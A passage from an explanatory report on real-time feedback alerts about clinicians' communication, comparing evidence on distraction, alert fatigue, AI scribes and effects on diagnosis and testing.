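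One student warned that a sudden long vibration could startle someone in a quiet room such as a clinic, and Rego and Montague note that users can mistake some patterns for a call or a text message. Another student thought that flashing colours would be unobtrusive on a video call but distracting in person, which is a reason to be careful about applying ReflectLive's results to an exam room. Although the summary round was the least demanding, 12 of the 18 students wanted a summary combined with either vibration or colours, so they may have thought the extra effort worthwhile.

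Students with interviewing experience found vibration less demanding than the others did (4.8 against 7.0). This matches what Faucett and colleagues observed about experienced clinicians, but only five students had experience, so the difference could easily be due to chance (P=.26).

### What clinicians expect before they try it

Clinicians who have only heard about live alerts are more worried than those who have used them. For *Battling Bias in Primary Care Encounters* (2022), Dirks, Beneteau and colleagues interviewed 21 primary care clinicians about tools to counter implicit bias, unintended prejudice that can affect how a clinician treats patients from some groups. Several proposed live alerts themselves. One wanted feedback to appear in the patient's chart as they worked on it. Another suggested a reminder to turn away from the computer and face the patient for two minutes, but also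 said that when a patient feels uncomfortable, the last thing they want is to pay more attention to a screen. A third already felt so overtaxed by the computer that more flags "might be the last straw". Others worried about stress and losing time in short visits.

In *Designing Communication Feedback Systems To Reduce Healthcare Providers' Implicit Biases*, Bascom, Casanova-Perez and colleagues (2024) showed 24 primary care clinicians mock-ups of three tools: a dashboard, a guided reflection after the visit and a live nudge. The nudge took several forms, including smartwatch notifications, changes in the room's lighting and a digital picture frame in which a tree grew and blossomed. The mock-ups contained invented data, and nobody used them during a conversation.

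Twenty of the 24 were hesitant about live nudges, and 17 said that feedback during the visit could be distracting, overwhelming or confusing. One found it ironic that a doctor would have to look away from the patient to read a reminder on a watch to look at the patient more. Nearly all preferred the dashboard. Four liked the nudge as encouragement.

The clinicians also worried about distracting the patient. A patient who notices an alert about bias might take it as evidence that the doctor is prejudiced, whether or not the alert is right. Bascom and colleagues responded by redesigning the nudge to highlight what the clinician was doing well, and this version received the best reactions. Praise is safer for a patient to see, but it doesn't alert the physician to mistakes such as interrupting someone.

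The ten clinicians who tried ReflectLive also worried at first that alerts would distract them, but their worry mostly faded within one visit. Bascom's participants never tried live alerts, so their hesitation is reliable evidence of whether clinicians would agree to use them, but weaker evidence of how distracting the alerts would be.

ReflectLive's users may also have been too positive. They used the display once, with an actor, and gave their opinions to the people who had built it, which may have made them polite. The display was on the same screen as the patient, so checking it took only a small eye movement, whereas the clinicians in Bascom's study had to imagine a watch or a picture frame in a room where the patient could see them look away. People who had used Entendre, whose screen did stand in the room, gave it a middling score for distraction. Trying live feedback seems to reduce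 the worry about distraction, at least on video, but some clinicians still find it distracting.

### Missing things without noticing

Everything known about distraction from these systems comes from asking the users, but a clinician who misses a remark because she was looking at a display may not know she missed it.

Shah, Monkman and colleagues' *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* (2026) is a useful comparison, although it covers the use of medical records and not communication feedback. They studied recordings of sixteen family physicians, ten of them still in training, who each conducted two video visits with actors while documenting in the electronic record. Several trainees asked patients to repeat symptoms they had described while the trainee was using the record. One asked a patient whether she was married after she had mentioned her spouse several times.

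The physicians also hesitated, repeated words and restarted sentences more when they used the computer while talking to the patient. Yet their self-rated workload on the NASA Task Load Index was not significantly related to how much they used the computer. The recordings showed strain that the questionnaire did not detect. If the same holds for live alerts, clinicians who say the alerts don't distract them could be honestly mistaken.

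The comparison is limited because physicians in these visits typically spent between 30% and 42% of the time working on the computer, which is far more demanding than glancing at two circles. Those who tried to enter orders or book follow-up appointments during the visit received the lowest scores for patient-centredness in their groups, but with 16 participants, none of the study's statistical comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Researchers could easily copy the method by planting facts in an actor's script, timing some of them to coincide with an alert, and counting how many the clinician later recalls or asks about again.

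### Language models and smart glasses

As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have tested live alerts about a clinician's manner with real patients, and no one seems to have measured their effect on patients. In 2017, Faucett and colleagues planned to test ReflectLive in clinics and link it to patients' outcomes. Newer work with language models has mostly been limited to training. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, for example, physicians practise in writing, so they can stop to read a comment without keeping a real patient waiting.

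The closest recent test of live help in conversation comes from research interviews. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), interviewers received suggestions from an AI system while they talked. They valued it as a safeguard against zoning out in a long session or forgetting a detail. But they also described "juggling" their own questions with the suggestions, and one compared it to talking with two people at once. System delays also disturbed the flow of the conversation.

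Good suggestions could take more effort to evaluate than poor ones, presumably because an interviewer can dismiss a poor one immediately. More accurate models would therefore produce fewer false alerts without necessarily reducing the attention each alert takes. Suggested questions are probably harder to handle than remarks about manner, though, because an interviewer has to compare a new question with her own, whereas a physician who learns that she interrupted the patient may only have to stop interrupting.

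Smart glasses could remove the need to look down at a watch or across at a screen. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes two small studies that placed displays near the face of the person the wearer was talking to. The first had twelve wearers in a simulated conversation, and the second had twelve with trained conversation partners. Wearers generally preferred circular progress displays to bars or text labels, and reported less distraction when monitoring information with the circles. ReflectLive's users also found its talk-time circles easy to read at a glance. A sentence in the same position would make the wearer read while listening, so a language model's detailed feedback may be of little use during the visit.

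The glasses would still affect the patient. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), another survey, reports that their acceptance in healthcare depends partly on how they affect the interaction between professional and patient. If the physician wore them, the man with the burning chest would see her eyes stay near his face but would not know whether she was looking at him or at the display.

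## How alerts add up over a working day

At the error rates assumed earlier, the physician gets about 5.4 live alerts in a 15-minute visit. Over 20 visits, that makes 108 alerts a day, about 54 of them false. If each alert takes five seconds of her attention, all 108 take nine minutes, not counting the time she needs to return to what each patient was saying.

No published study seems to have followed clinicians through a whole working day of communication alerts. Almost everything known about how alerts add up comes from clinical decision support, mostly from alerts about drugs and orders. These typically pop up in the electronic record when a doctor opens a chart or prescribes, and the doctor usually has to click to close them.

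Five seconds is a fair estimate of the time a clinician spends on a pop-up. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019, cited in Khan and Schnipper's 2026 *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*) found that 53,106 pop-ups a month took clinicians at a large academic health system about 71 hours, or 4.8 seconds each. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) reports that clinicians took a median of seven seconds to respond to a pop-up, and that a quarter of responses took 15 seconds or more. At seven seconds each, 108 alerts would take almost 13 minutes. A buzz on the wrist might take less time, because it has no text to read.

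Clinicians already receive other alerts during visits. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied a network of health centres in and around New York City. A typical primary care clinician there received 3.2 reminders and 0.7 drug alerts per visit, or about 78 alerts over 20 visits. Communication alerts would raise that to about 186.

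### What override rates can show

Clinicians dismiss most drug alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them, meaning they dismissed the warning and went ahead. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), which covers more kinds of drug alert, rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. A 2006 review that Ancker and colleagues cite gives nearly the same range, so two decades of work on better alerts have not visibly changed it.

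Overriding an alert is often the right decision. In the studies covered by the 2020 review, expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Primary care clinicians in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which is reasonable before changing someone's treatment.

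A high override rate can't show whether clinicians are tired of alerts or using good judgment. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They recommend first recording how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, then looking for a significant and lasting fall in that rate.

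That measure would suit communication alerts but take more work to collect. A physician can ignore a red circle or a buzz without clicking anything, so the system keeps no record of an override. Researchers would have to check the recordings to see whether she stopped interrupting after each correct alert, and compare her first weeks with later ones.

### Why clinicians stop responding

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive so many alerts, many of them useless, that they can't pick out the ones that matter. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it. Overloaded clinicians need fewer alerts, while desensitized ones might respond again to an alert that looks new.

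Researchers analysed records from 112 clinicians between January 2010 and June 2013, covering about 431,000 visits and almost 1.6 million alerts. Most alerts were reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for those who received fewer. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, including how many conditions patients had, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any reminder.

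About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in this share. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance. These results fit overload better than general busyness, but the study was observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in ways the records don't show.

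For live alerts, this suggests that the number per visit matters more than the number per day. Communication alerts would also repeat often, because the software monitors only a few behaviours. But clinicians may find an alert about a second interruption more informative than a second reminder about the same vaccine, because it reports a new event.

The evidence on desensitization is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and acceptance fell after an early peak for only one. It was for the flu vaccine, which patients who came late in the season had probably already received elsewhere. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), doctors accepted between 60% and 66% of narrowly targeted alerts about anti-inflammatory drugs in every year from 2020 to 2024. By contrast,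 in a randomized study cited by Ancker and colleagues, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' own study typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have been desensitized long before the new ones appeared.

False alerts give clinicians a good reason to stop responding. In other settings, people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it turns out to be right, a pattern called probability matching. Suppose half of the physician's 108 alerts are correct, so she responds to half of them, but she cannot tell which are correct. She then acts on 27 of the 54 correct alerts and 27 of the 54 false ones. As her communication improves, the share of false alerts grows, which would give her reason to ignore even more alerts.

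Wearable sensors on hospital patients are a closer comparison in one respect, because they also measure continuously and send an alert when a value crosses a threshold. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), alerting had mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined it and positive effects in 14. Frequent false alarms interrupted staff and led some to ignore alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse. Staff in some hospitals disabled the alarms.

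### Removing alerts and choosing better ones

Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital. Of the 150 respondents included in the analysis of alerts, 76% thought alerts were useful, but 81% found them excessive and 55% sometimes dismissed them without reading them. Only a quarter of the staff took part, and people annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to respond.

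The hospital then removed two kinds of alert that together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One told doctors that a drug was powerful, and the other warned that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription with seven or more drugs. Removing the first alert caused no rise in prescriptions for powerful drugs, so it had probably achieved little. But the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point after the second alert was removed. Takizawa and colleagues observed no harm to patients. They tracked prescribing but did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which is the main benefit a hospital would hope for.

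Ancker and colleagues cite a study that did look for this benefit. After a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts, down from 93%.

Choosing the right moment and the right patients seems to help more. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% before the sinusitis alert went live to 30% afterwards. The study had no randomized control group, but supportive care for sinusitis, which the alert was not meant to change, stayed about the same. Seven seconds is little time for an improvement of that size.

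Clinicians respond much less often to alerts they can easily ignore. The randomized trial *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) compared interruptive and passive alerts based on a statistical model that estimates suicide risk. Clinicians who saw the interruptive alert decided to screen the patient at 18 times the rate of those who saw the passive one. Even so, they documented a screening in only 22% of visits, up from 8% in the same clinics a year earlier.

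The hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped only 1% (517 of 52,146). The levels also reflected how serious the problem was, so the format alone does not explain the gap.

Designers of communication feedback therefore face a tradeoff. A passive display demands less of the physician's attention but may change nothing, and the ten clinicians who tried ReflectLive gave little attention to its interruption counter. An alert that she must close would probably get a response, but it would interrupt the conversation it was supposed to improve. Letting her postpone the alert may not help. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians who postponed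 a pop-up about smoking spent as much time on it as those who completed it, partly because it came back.

### Interruptions and unfinished tasks

The time clinicians spend on alerts does not account for any errors the alerts cause. For *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (2018), Westbrook, Raban and colleagues shadowed 36 emergency physicians at a Sydney hospital for 120 hours. Observers recorded each task and interruption, and a pharmacist who had not seen these records then checked the prescriptions for errors.

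Physicians were interrupted 7.9 times an hour overall and 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. Observers saw 28 physicians write 239 orders, which contained 208 errors. Of these, 27 were clinical errors, such as the wrong drug or dose, and 181 were procedural, such as an unclear abbreviation. When physicians were interrupted while prescribing, their rate of clinical errors was 2.82 times as high, with a plausible range of 1.23 to 6.49, but their rate of procedural errors hardly changed.

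Westbrook and colleagues suggest that interruptions do more damage to choosing the right drug than to writing the correct abbreviation, because choosing a drug takes more thought. Physicians who scored higher on a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, made fewer errors of both kinds. The range around 2.82 is wide because there were few clinical errors. The study covered only day shifts in one emergency department and could not show that the interruptions caused the errors.

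Physicians also multitasked for 20.1% of their prescribing time, and the rate of procedural errors was 1.86 times as high when they did. Westbrook and colleagues counted an interruption only when an outside event made the physician change tasks. By this definition, a live alert interrupts a physician if it makes her stop taking the history to think about her manner, but she is multitasking if she keeps listening while she thinks about it.

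Other research gives firmer evidence of delay and strain than of error. The 2026 review *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* links interruptions to heavier mental workload, poorer awareness of the situation and delayed tasks, but only one of its studies linked them to a higher rate of task errors. An earlier observational study by Westbrook's group, which Patient Safety Learning summarizes in *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*, found that interruptions affected 11% of emergency doctors' tasks. The doctors spent less time on those tasks and sometimes did not return to them.

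Doctors may also fail to return to a patient's story after an interruption, and live alerts would interrupt it often. At 5.4 alerts per 15-minute visit, a physician would get about 22 an hour while seeing patients. Primary care physicians face about 3.9 interruptions an hour from all other causes, according to *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*. That paper's own three experiments found no effect of interruptions on diagnosis.

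### How far this applies to communication alerts

Ignoring a communication alert usually does less harm than ignoring a drug alert. Wrongly dismissing an allergy warning can kill the patient, while ignoring an alert about interrupting may mean missing part of the patient's account, which the doctor can still ask for later. Communication alerts also do not block orders, so they cannot delay treatment directly.

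Khan and Schnipper interviewed hospital clinicians, who wanted alerts to interrupt them only as much as the danger required and accepted false alarms for serious threats. By that standard, communication alerts should be among the least interruptive and should rarely be false. Several clinicians also wanted less urgent alerts in batches to handle when they had time, which for communication feedback would mean a summary after the visit.

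Communication alerts are timed worse than drug alerts because they arrive while someone is speaking. A drug alert appears when the doctor has already turned to the computer to prescribe, and clinicians still complain about when pop-ups arrive. One hospital clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) opened charts with a specific goal, so a prompt about something else was "not a priority". The nine minutes a day may not lengthen visits, because they overlap with the patient's words. A clinic that measured only the length of visits would then find no effect, even if the physician had half listened during those minutes.

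Fatigue from communication alerts could also lead clinicians to dismiss safety alerts, but the evidence mostly shows that false alerts encourage automatic dismissal of other alerts of the same kind. For example, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false drug alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss correct drug alerts.

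Ancker and colleagues, however, found no evidence that more alerts of one kind make clinicians less likely to accept another kind. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, with acceptance about 1.9 times as high for each additional drug alert. Those who received more reminders also accepted more drug alerts, although fewer than 1% of drug alerts were accepted overall. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a factor they did not measure, such as patients who take many drugs, explains the link between drug alerts and reminder acceptance. The results therefore do not rule out that extra alerts of one kind reduce acceptance of another. Comments on a doctor's manner might have a different effect, because drug alerts and reminders both concern the patient's care.

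Primary care doctors worry that AI will bring more alerts. For *Partners in Practice*, Agur Cohen, Heymann and Levkovich (2025) held four focus groups in Israel with 40 participants, mostly family physicians. Participants said excessive notifications in current systems distract them and make them less efficient. They wanted AI tools to be "silent partners" that help when needed without drawing much of the doctor's attention away from the patient. The groups discussed AI in general, not communication feedback, but a live alert about the doctor's manner is hard to reconcile with that wish.

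Studies of AI tools already in use do little to settle how alerts add up over a working day. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies and found that they often focused more on the tools' performance than on clinicians' experience.

Hospital committees may also keep alerts that clinicians have stopped using. At the hospital Khan and Schnipper studied, staff who approve and maintain alerts said they preferred too many to too few and rarely retired old ones. One considered a pop-up that clinicians accept 20% of the time "really good". A health system that judged communication alerts the same way could consider them successful even if clinicians ignored four out of five.

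### Scribes save time without alerting anyone

An ambient scribe also runs during the visit, but the clinician doesn't have to respond to it while the patient is talking. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) studied nine clinicians at Singapore General Hospital, each in one clinic session with the hospital's own scribe and one without. Observers in the consultation rooms timed 169 consultations, 78 of them with the scribe.

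With the scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation instead of 5.3, a drop of 15%. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation, up from 69.6%. Consultation length did not change significantly (10.9 minutes with the scribe and 11.5 without). Of 39 patients who answered a survey, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more.

These results probably show the scribe at its best, because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose experienced users, who picked which sessions were observed, and the observers knew when the scribe was on. In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026), observers measured a saving of 42.7 seconds per consultation, again with no change in consultation length, but neither doctors nor patients thought that communication had improved. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) compared emergency department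 records and found that doctors who used a scribe spent 72.6 seconds less on documentation per patient.

The table compares those savings with the nine minutes a day that live alerts would take.

| Setting | Documentation time saved per visit | Saved over 20 visits | Nine minutes of alerts as a share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore outpatient clinics | 48 seconds | 16 minutes | 56% |
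| General practice | 43 seconds | 14 minutes | 63% |
| Emergency department | 73 seconds | 24 minutes | 37% |

A minute spent on alerts is not equivalent to a minute spent on documentation, because live alerts always take attention during the visit, while doctors can do some of their documentation after the patient leaves. Alerts could also undo part of the gain in eye contact. If the physician looked away for five seconds at each of her 5.4 alerts, she would lose 27 seconds of eye contact, or 3% of a 15-minute visit. That is a little less than half of what the Singapore clinicians gained.

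## How feedback on conversation can change a diagnosis indirectly

An alert that the physician interrupted the man with the burning chest can affect her diagnosis and treatment even though it contains nothing about angina or reflux. She may miss something he says because the alert distracts her. She may hear a different account of his illness because she changes how she asks and listens. Or they may settle on a different treatment because she has found out what worries him and what he wants.

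Feedback that changes a physician's decision can make it better or worse. When a physician lets a patient with chest pain finish speaking and then orders fewer tests, the patient is better off if he has reflux but in danger if he has a blocked artery. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart only if they know what the patient has, which they do in studies that use written cases or actors but often don't in ordinary clinics.

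Whether feedback reduces diagnostic errors depends partly on what counts as one. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists several definitions. Most cover diagnoses that are missed, wrong or late, but the US National Academies also count a failure to explain the diagnosis to the patient. By that definition, a physician makes an error if she correctly identifies reflux but her patient goes home believing he has heart disease. Feedback that got her to use teach-back could prevent that error without changing her medical reasoning. The experiments below use the narrower meaning and measure whether the doctor named the right disease.

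### Lost attention

A research group in Rotterdam ran two experiments on whether a patient's behaviour can distract a doctor from the illness. In *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis*, Schmidt, van Gog and colleagues (2017) gave 63 family medicine trainees six written cases, three simple and three complex, in which the patient was either neutral or difficult. According to the trade magazine Management in Practice, the difficult patients were demanding or aggressive, questioned the doctor's competence, ignored advice or acted utterly helpless.

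On a scale from 0 to 1, the trainees' diagnoses scored 0.54 for difficult patients and 0.64 for neutral ones. The trainees spent about as long on both, so they had not rushed the difficult patients. Management in Practice reports that misdiagnosis was 42% more likely for difficult patients than for neutral ones in complex cases, but only 6% more likely in simple cases. Trainees who deliberately went back over a case raised their average score from 0.60 to 0.68, but this did not make up for the effect of the patient's behaviour.

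Mamede, van Gog and colleagues then looked for the cause in *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (2016). They gave 74 internal medicine trainees eight written cases, half with a difficult patient and half with a neutral one. The two versions of each case differed only in the patient's behaviour. Some difficult patients threatened the doctor or accused them of discrimination, according to the trade publication IrishHealthPro. Scores were again lower for difficult patients, at 0.41 against 0.51, and the time spent was again similar.

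After each diagnosis, the trainees wrote down what they remembered. They recalled 29.8% of the clinical findings for difficult patients, compared with 32.5% for neutral patients. They recalled more of the difficult patients' behaviour, 25.5% compared with 17.9% for neutral patients. Mamede and colleagues concluded that the trainees had used part of their mental resources to deal with the behaviour, which left less for the illness.

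The memory results fit that explanation but don't prove it. The trainees forgot only slightly more of the clinical findings, which seems a small loss to explain a ten-point drop in accuracy. Threats and accusations also provoke emotion, and Schmidt and colleagues found that trainees liked the difficult patients less. A doctor who dislikes a patient may remember the findings but weigh them badly.

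Experiments on interruptions, which take attention without insulting anyone, gave a different result. In *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015), 152 trainees and 46 experienced emergency physicians diagnosed 20 written cases and were interrupted during half of them. Monteiro's doctoral thesis, *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy* (2013), describes the procedure. A simulated page gave the doctor a four-digit phone extension to remember. The case then disappeared from the screen until the doctor correctly answered an unrelated multiple-choice question. After making the diagnosis, the doctor had to enter the extension from memory.

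Interruptions had no effect on accuracy in either group. They added about eight seconds to each case, excluding the time spent on the question. Monteiro's thesis estimates the delay at about three seconds after accounting for page length. The doctors paid attention to the interruptions, since the emergency physicians remembered 84% of the extensions and the trainees 74%. Monteiro calculated that the experiment could detect a four-percentage-point difference in accuracy, so it should have detected a drop like the one in Rotterdam.

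Schmidt and Mamede later helped run the three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, which used cases from their group's earlier work. In the first, trainees in Saudi Arabia had to solve word puzzles partway through a case. The second used realistic interruptions, such as an intern asking whether new information changed a different patient's diagnosis. These came between the case history and the examination results, and trainees couldn't reread the history. The third added time pressure, with a display that showed trainees as behind schedule however fast they worked.

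The next table compares all these experiments, with scores converted to a percentage of the maximum. The last experiment gave full marks for partly correct diagnoses, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

| What competed for attention | Doctors | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult patient | 63 family medicine trainees | 54% | 64% |
| Difficult patient | 74 internal medicine trainees | 41% | 51% |
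| Page and quiz question | 152 trainees | 43% | 44% |
| Page and quiz question | 46 emergency physicians | 70% | 70% |
| Word puzzles | 42 trainees | 44% | 46% |
| Messages from colleagues | 78 trainees | 48% | 47% |
| Messages from colleagues, with time pressure | 30 trainees | 42% | 37% |

Small samples alone can't explain why the results for difficult patients and interruptions differ. In the experiment with 78 trainees, the published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a seven-point loss to an eight-point gain, so a ten-point loss is unlikely.

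The kind of distraction probably matters. A page about a phone extension has nothing to do with the patient, so the doctor can deal with it and return to the case. When the patient is hostile, the doctor has to handle the hostility while diagnosing the illness. A live alert is as brief as a page, but it concerns how the doctor is communicating with the patient. The doctor may therefore keep self-monitoring, which one ReflectLive user found hard, long after the alert has gone.

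The interruption experiments also did not test the most obvious way an alert could cause a missed diagnosis, which is by distracting the doctor just as a patient mentions something important. All the doctors had the findings in writing. Monteiro's participants could reread the case after answering the question, and the trainees who could not go back had already finished reading the history when the message arrived. If the physician's watch buzzes while the man says the pain wakes him at night, she has no text to reread.

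Evidence from clinical work suggests that interruptions do some harm. Sloane, Donkin and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, cite a study in which radiology trainees were 12% more likely to make diagnostic errors in their final reports when someone had interrupted them. Busy shifts could cause both interruptions and errors, which would make the interruptions look more harmful than they are. Sloane and colleagues suggest that an interview with an acutely ill patient may be one of the critical moments when nobody should interrupt the clinician. Live alerts about communication would arrive mostly during interviews.

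Criticism in the feedback could harm diagnosis more than the interruption does. *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice*, a review of incivility in healthcare, describes an experiment by Katz and colleagues in which trainee anaesthetists took part in simulated surgery on a patient whose blood pressure fell because of hidden bleeding. When the surgeon was polite, 91% of trainees handled the emergency acceptably, compared with 64% when the surgeon was rude, though only to the nurses. Many of the trainees who failed had not recognized the problem.

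An automated alert is much milder than a surgeon's rudeness, and nobody else in the room needs to know about it. But a physician who reads that she is dominating the conversation may feel judged, and a neutral tone or a simple symbol might distract her less. Khan and colleagues note that in experiments, a stressful encounter seems to temporarily reduce the mental resources doctors have for a clinical problem. They want researchers to test this in real clinics, because most studies of how doctors think have been experiments or simulations.

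A distracted doctor may also order more tests instead of making an outright mistake. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning*, a narrative review, describes a study in which 25 physicians watched recorded consultations and thought aloud. They were more likely to miss key information when the recording contained two complicating factors, such as a patient who spoke little English and was emotionally volatile. In a similar study of ten physicians, those who faced both factors felt less certain and wanted more information, including additional tests. These studies are small, but they suggest that an alert could matter most in visits that are already difficult, which are also the visits in which the software is likely to flag the most problems.

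### A different history

Feedback on communication is meant to change how clinicians talk, which can change what patients tell them. Doctors rely heavily on the patient's account to make a diagnosis. Khan and colleagues describe a widely used scheme for classifying diagnostic errors that lists history-taking as one of seven stages at which a diagnosis can go wrong.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a few more sentences from a patient could matter. Suppose the physician thinks there is a 20% chance that the man's pain comes from his heart. She lets him keep talking, and he says that it comes after meals and when he lies down. If patients with heart pain give that description half as often as patients with other causes, the chance falls to 11%. If he had said instead that it comes when he climbs stairs, and patients with heart pain say this three times as often, the chance would rise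 to 43%. A physician who interrupted him would still estimate 20% in both cases and might order the same tests despite the difference in risk.

The history would get worse, though, if alerts also discouraged necessary questions, such as the one about his arm.

Research on this route has mostly measured diagnostic testing rather than whether diagnoses were correct. In *Patient-Centered Communication and Diagnostic Testing*, Epstein, Franks and colleagues (2005) sent actors with hidden recorders to 100 primary care physicians around Rochester, New York. The physicians had agreed to take part but did not know when the actors would come. One actor played a patient with typical reflux symptoms, and the other played a distressed patient with several unexplained symptoms, including unusual chest pain.

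Coders scored the recordings for patient-centred communication, which includes asking about patients' concerns, taking an interest in their circumstances and involving them in decisions. Epstein and colleagues then compared the scores with insurance records of spending on each physician's real patients. The third of physicians with the lowest scores had 11.0% higher spending on diagnostic tests than the others (plausible range 4.5% to 17.8%). Their total spending was 3.5% higher, almost entirely because of the tests.

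Physicians with high scores had longer visits, but visit length did not explain the difference. Visits averaged 18.8 minutes in the lowest-scoring third, 19.6 in the middle and 22.8 in the highest. Four extra minutes per visit would add 80 minutes to a day of 20 visits, far more than the nine minutes that live alerts might take. A health system that uses feedback to make its physicians more patient-centred should expect some of them to see fewer patients.

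Epstein and colleagues could not show that the physicians' manner affected their testing, because the insurance records covered 1996 to 1999 and the actors did not visit until 2000 and 2001. The study treats both spending and manner as signs of a physician's lasting style. A cautious physician might both order more tests and ask more closed questions, and coaching her to ask open ones might not make her less cautious. Some physicians may also attract patients who encourage conversation and want fewer tests.

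The researchers could not tell whether less testing was better, because they had no information on whether the extra tests were unnecessary or whether the physicians who ordered fewer missed more disease. They suspected that patients who feel understood trust their doctor more and press less for tests. If so, some of the tests would have served mainly to reassure patients.

The study's measure of each physician's style was also fairly unreliable. Physicians' scores with the two actors were only weakly correlated (0.39), and Epstein and colleagues estimated that a stable measure would take six visits. A scribe that records every visit would collect six in a morning. After-visit feedback could then describe a physician's habits with some confidence, while a live alert would react to a single conversation that may not be typical of her.

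Stewart and colleagues (2000), in *The Impact of Patient-Centered Care on Outcomes*, reported a larger difference, with patients having half as many tests and referrals when they felt that the visit had been patient-centred. This result depended on the patients' own impressions, but according to Epstein and colleagues, observers' scores of the consultations in Stewart's study were not related to testing. Software that analyzes recordings works more like the observers than like the patients. Illness may also explain part of the link, because sicker patients tend to rate their doctors lower and need more tests.

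A randomized trial of feedback came closer to testing cause and effect. Joshua Fenton led the trial at the University of California, Davis, and PCORI, a US organization that funds research on patient care, summarizes it. Researchers split 61 primary care doctors into two groups. Actors playing patients visited all of the doctors and asked for a test that would be of little use to the patient they were playing. In one group, the actor then dropped the role, told the doctor how well they had responded to the patient's concerns, and discussed six ways of responding without ordering the test. The other doctors received an email with guidelines on when the test was appropriate.

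Over the next nine months, actors made 155 more visits and again asked for tests of little value. Doctors in both groups ordered such a test in about a quarter of the visits. The feedback also made no difference to the tests the doctors ordered for their real patients.

This trial could show whether feedback improved doctors' decisions or only changed them, because the cases were written so that the requested test was unnecessary. It found no effect, but one is still possible. The doctors ordered fewer of these tests than expected, which left less to improve. They all worked in two clinics and may have shared what they learned, and some may have recognized the actors. Feedback after every recorded visit would also be much more frequent than the coaching in this trial. However, the actors gave personal advice directly about test ordering, which is more than a count of interruptions provides,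 and it did not change what the doctors ordered.

### A different treatment

Better communication can also change the treatment when the diagnosis stays the same. For example, doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and chest infections to patients who would recover without them, sometimes because they believe the patient expects a prescription.

Cals and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of point of care testing for C reactive protein and training in communication skills on antibiotic use in lower respiratory tract infections*, randomized Dutch general practices. Doctors with communication training prescribed antibiotics to 27% of patients, and doctors without it to 54%. Patients in both groups recovered about equally well. Little and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of internet-based training on antibiotic prescribing rates for acute respiratory-tract infections*, delivered training online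 to practices in six European countries. Antibiotic prescribing rates were 36% with communication training and 45% without.

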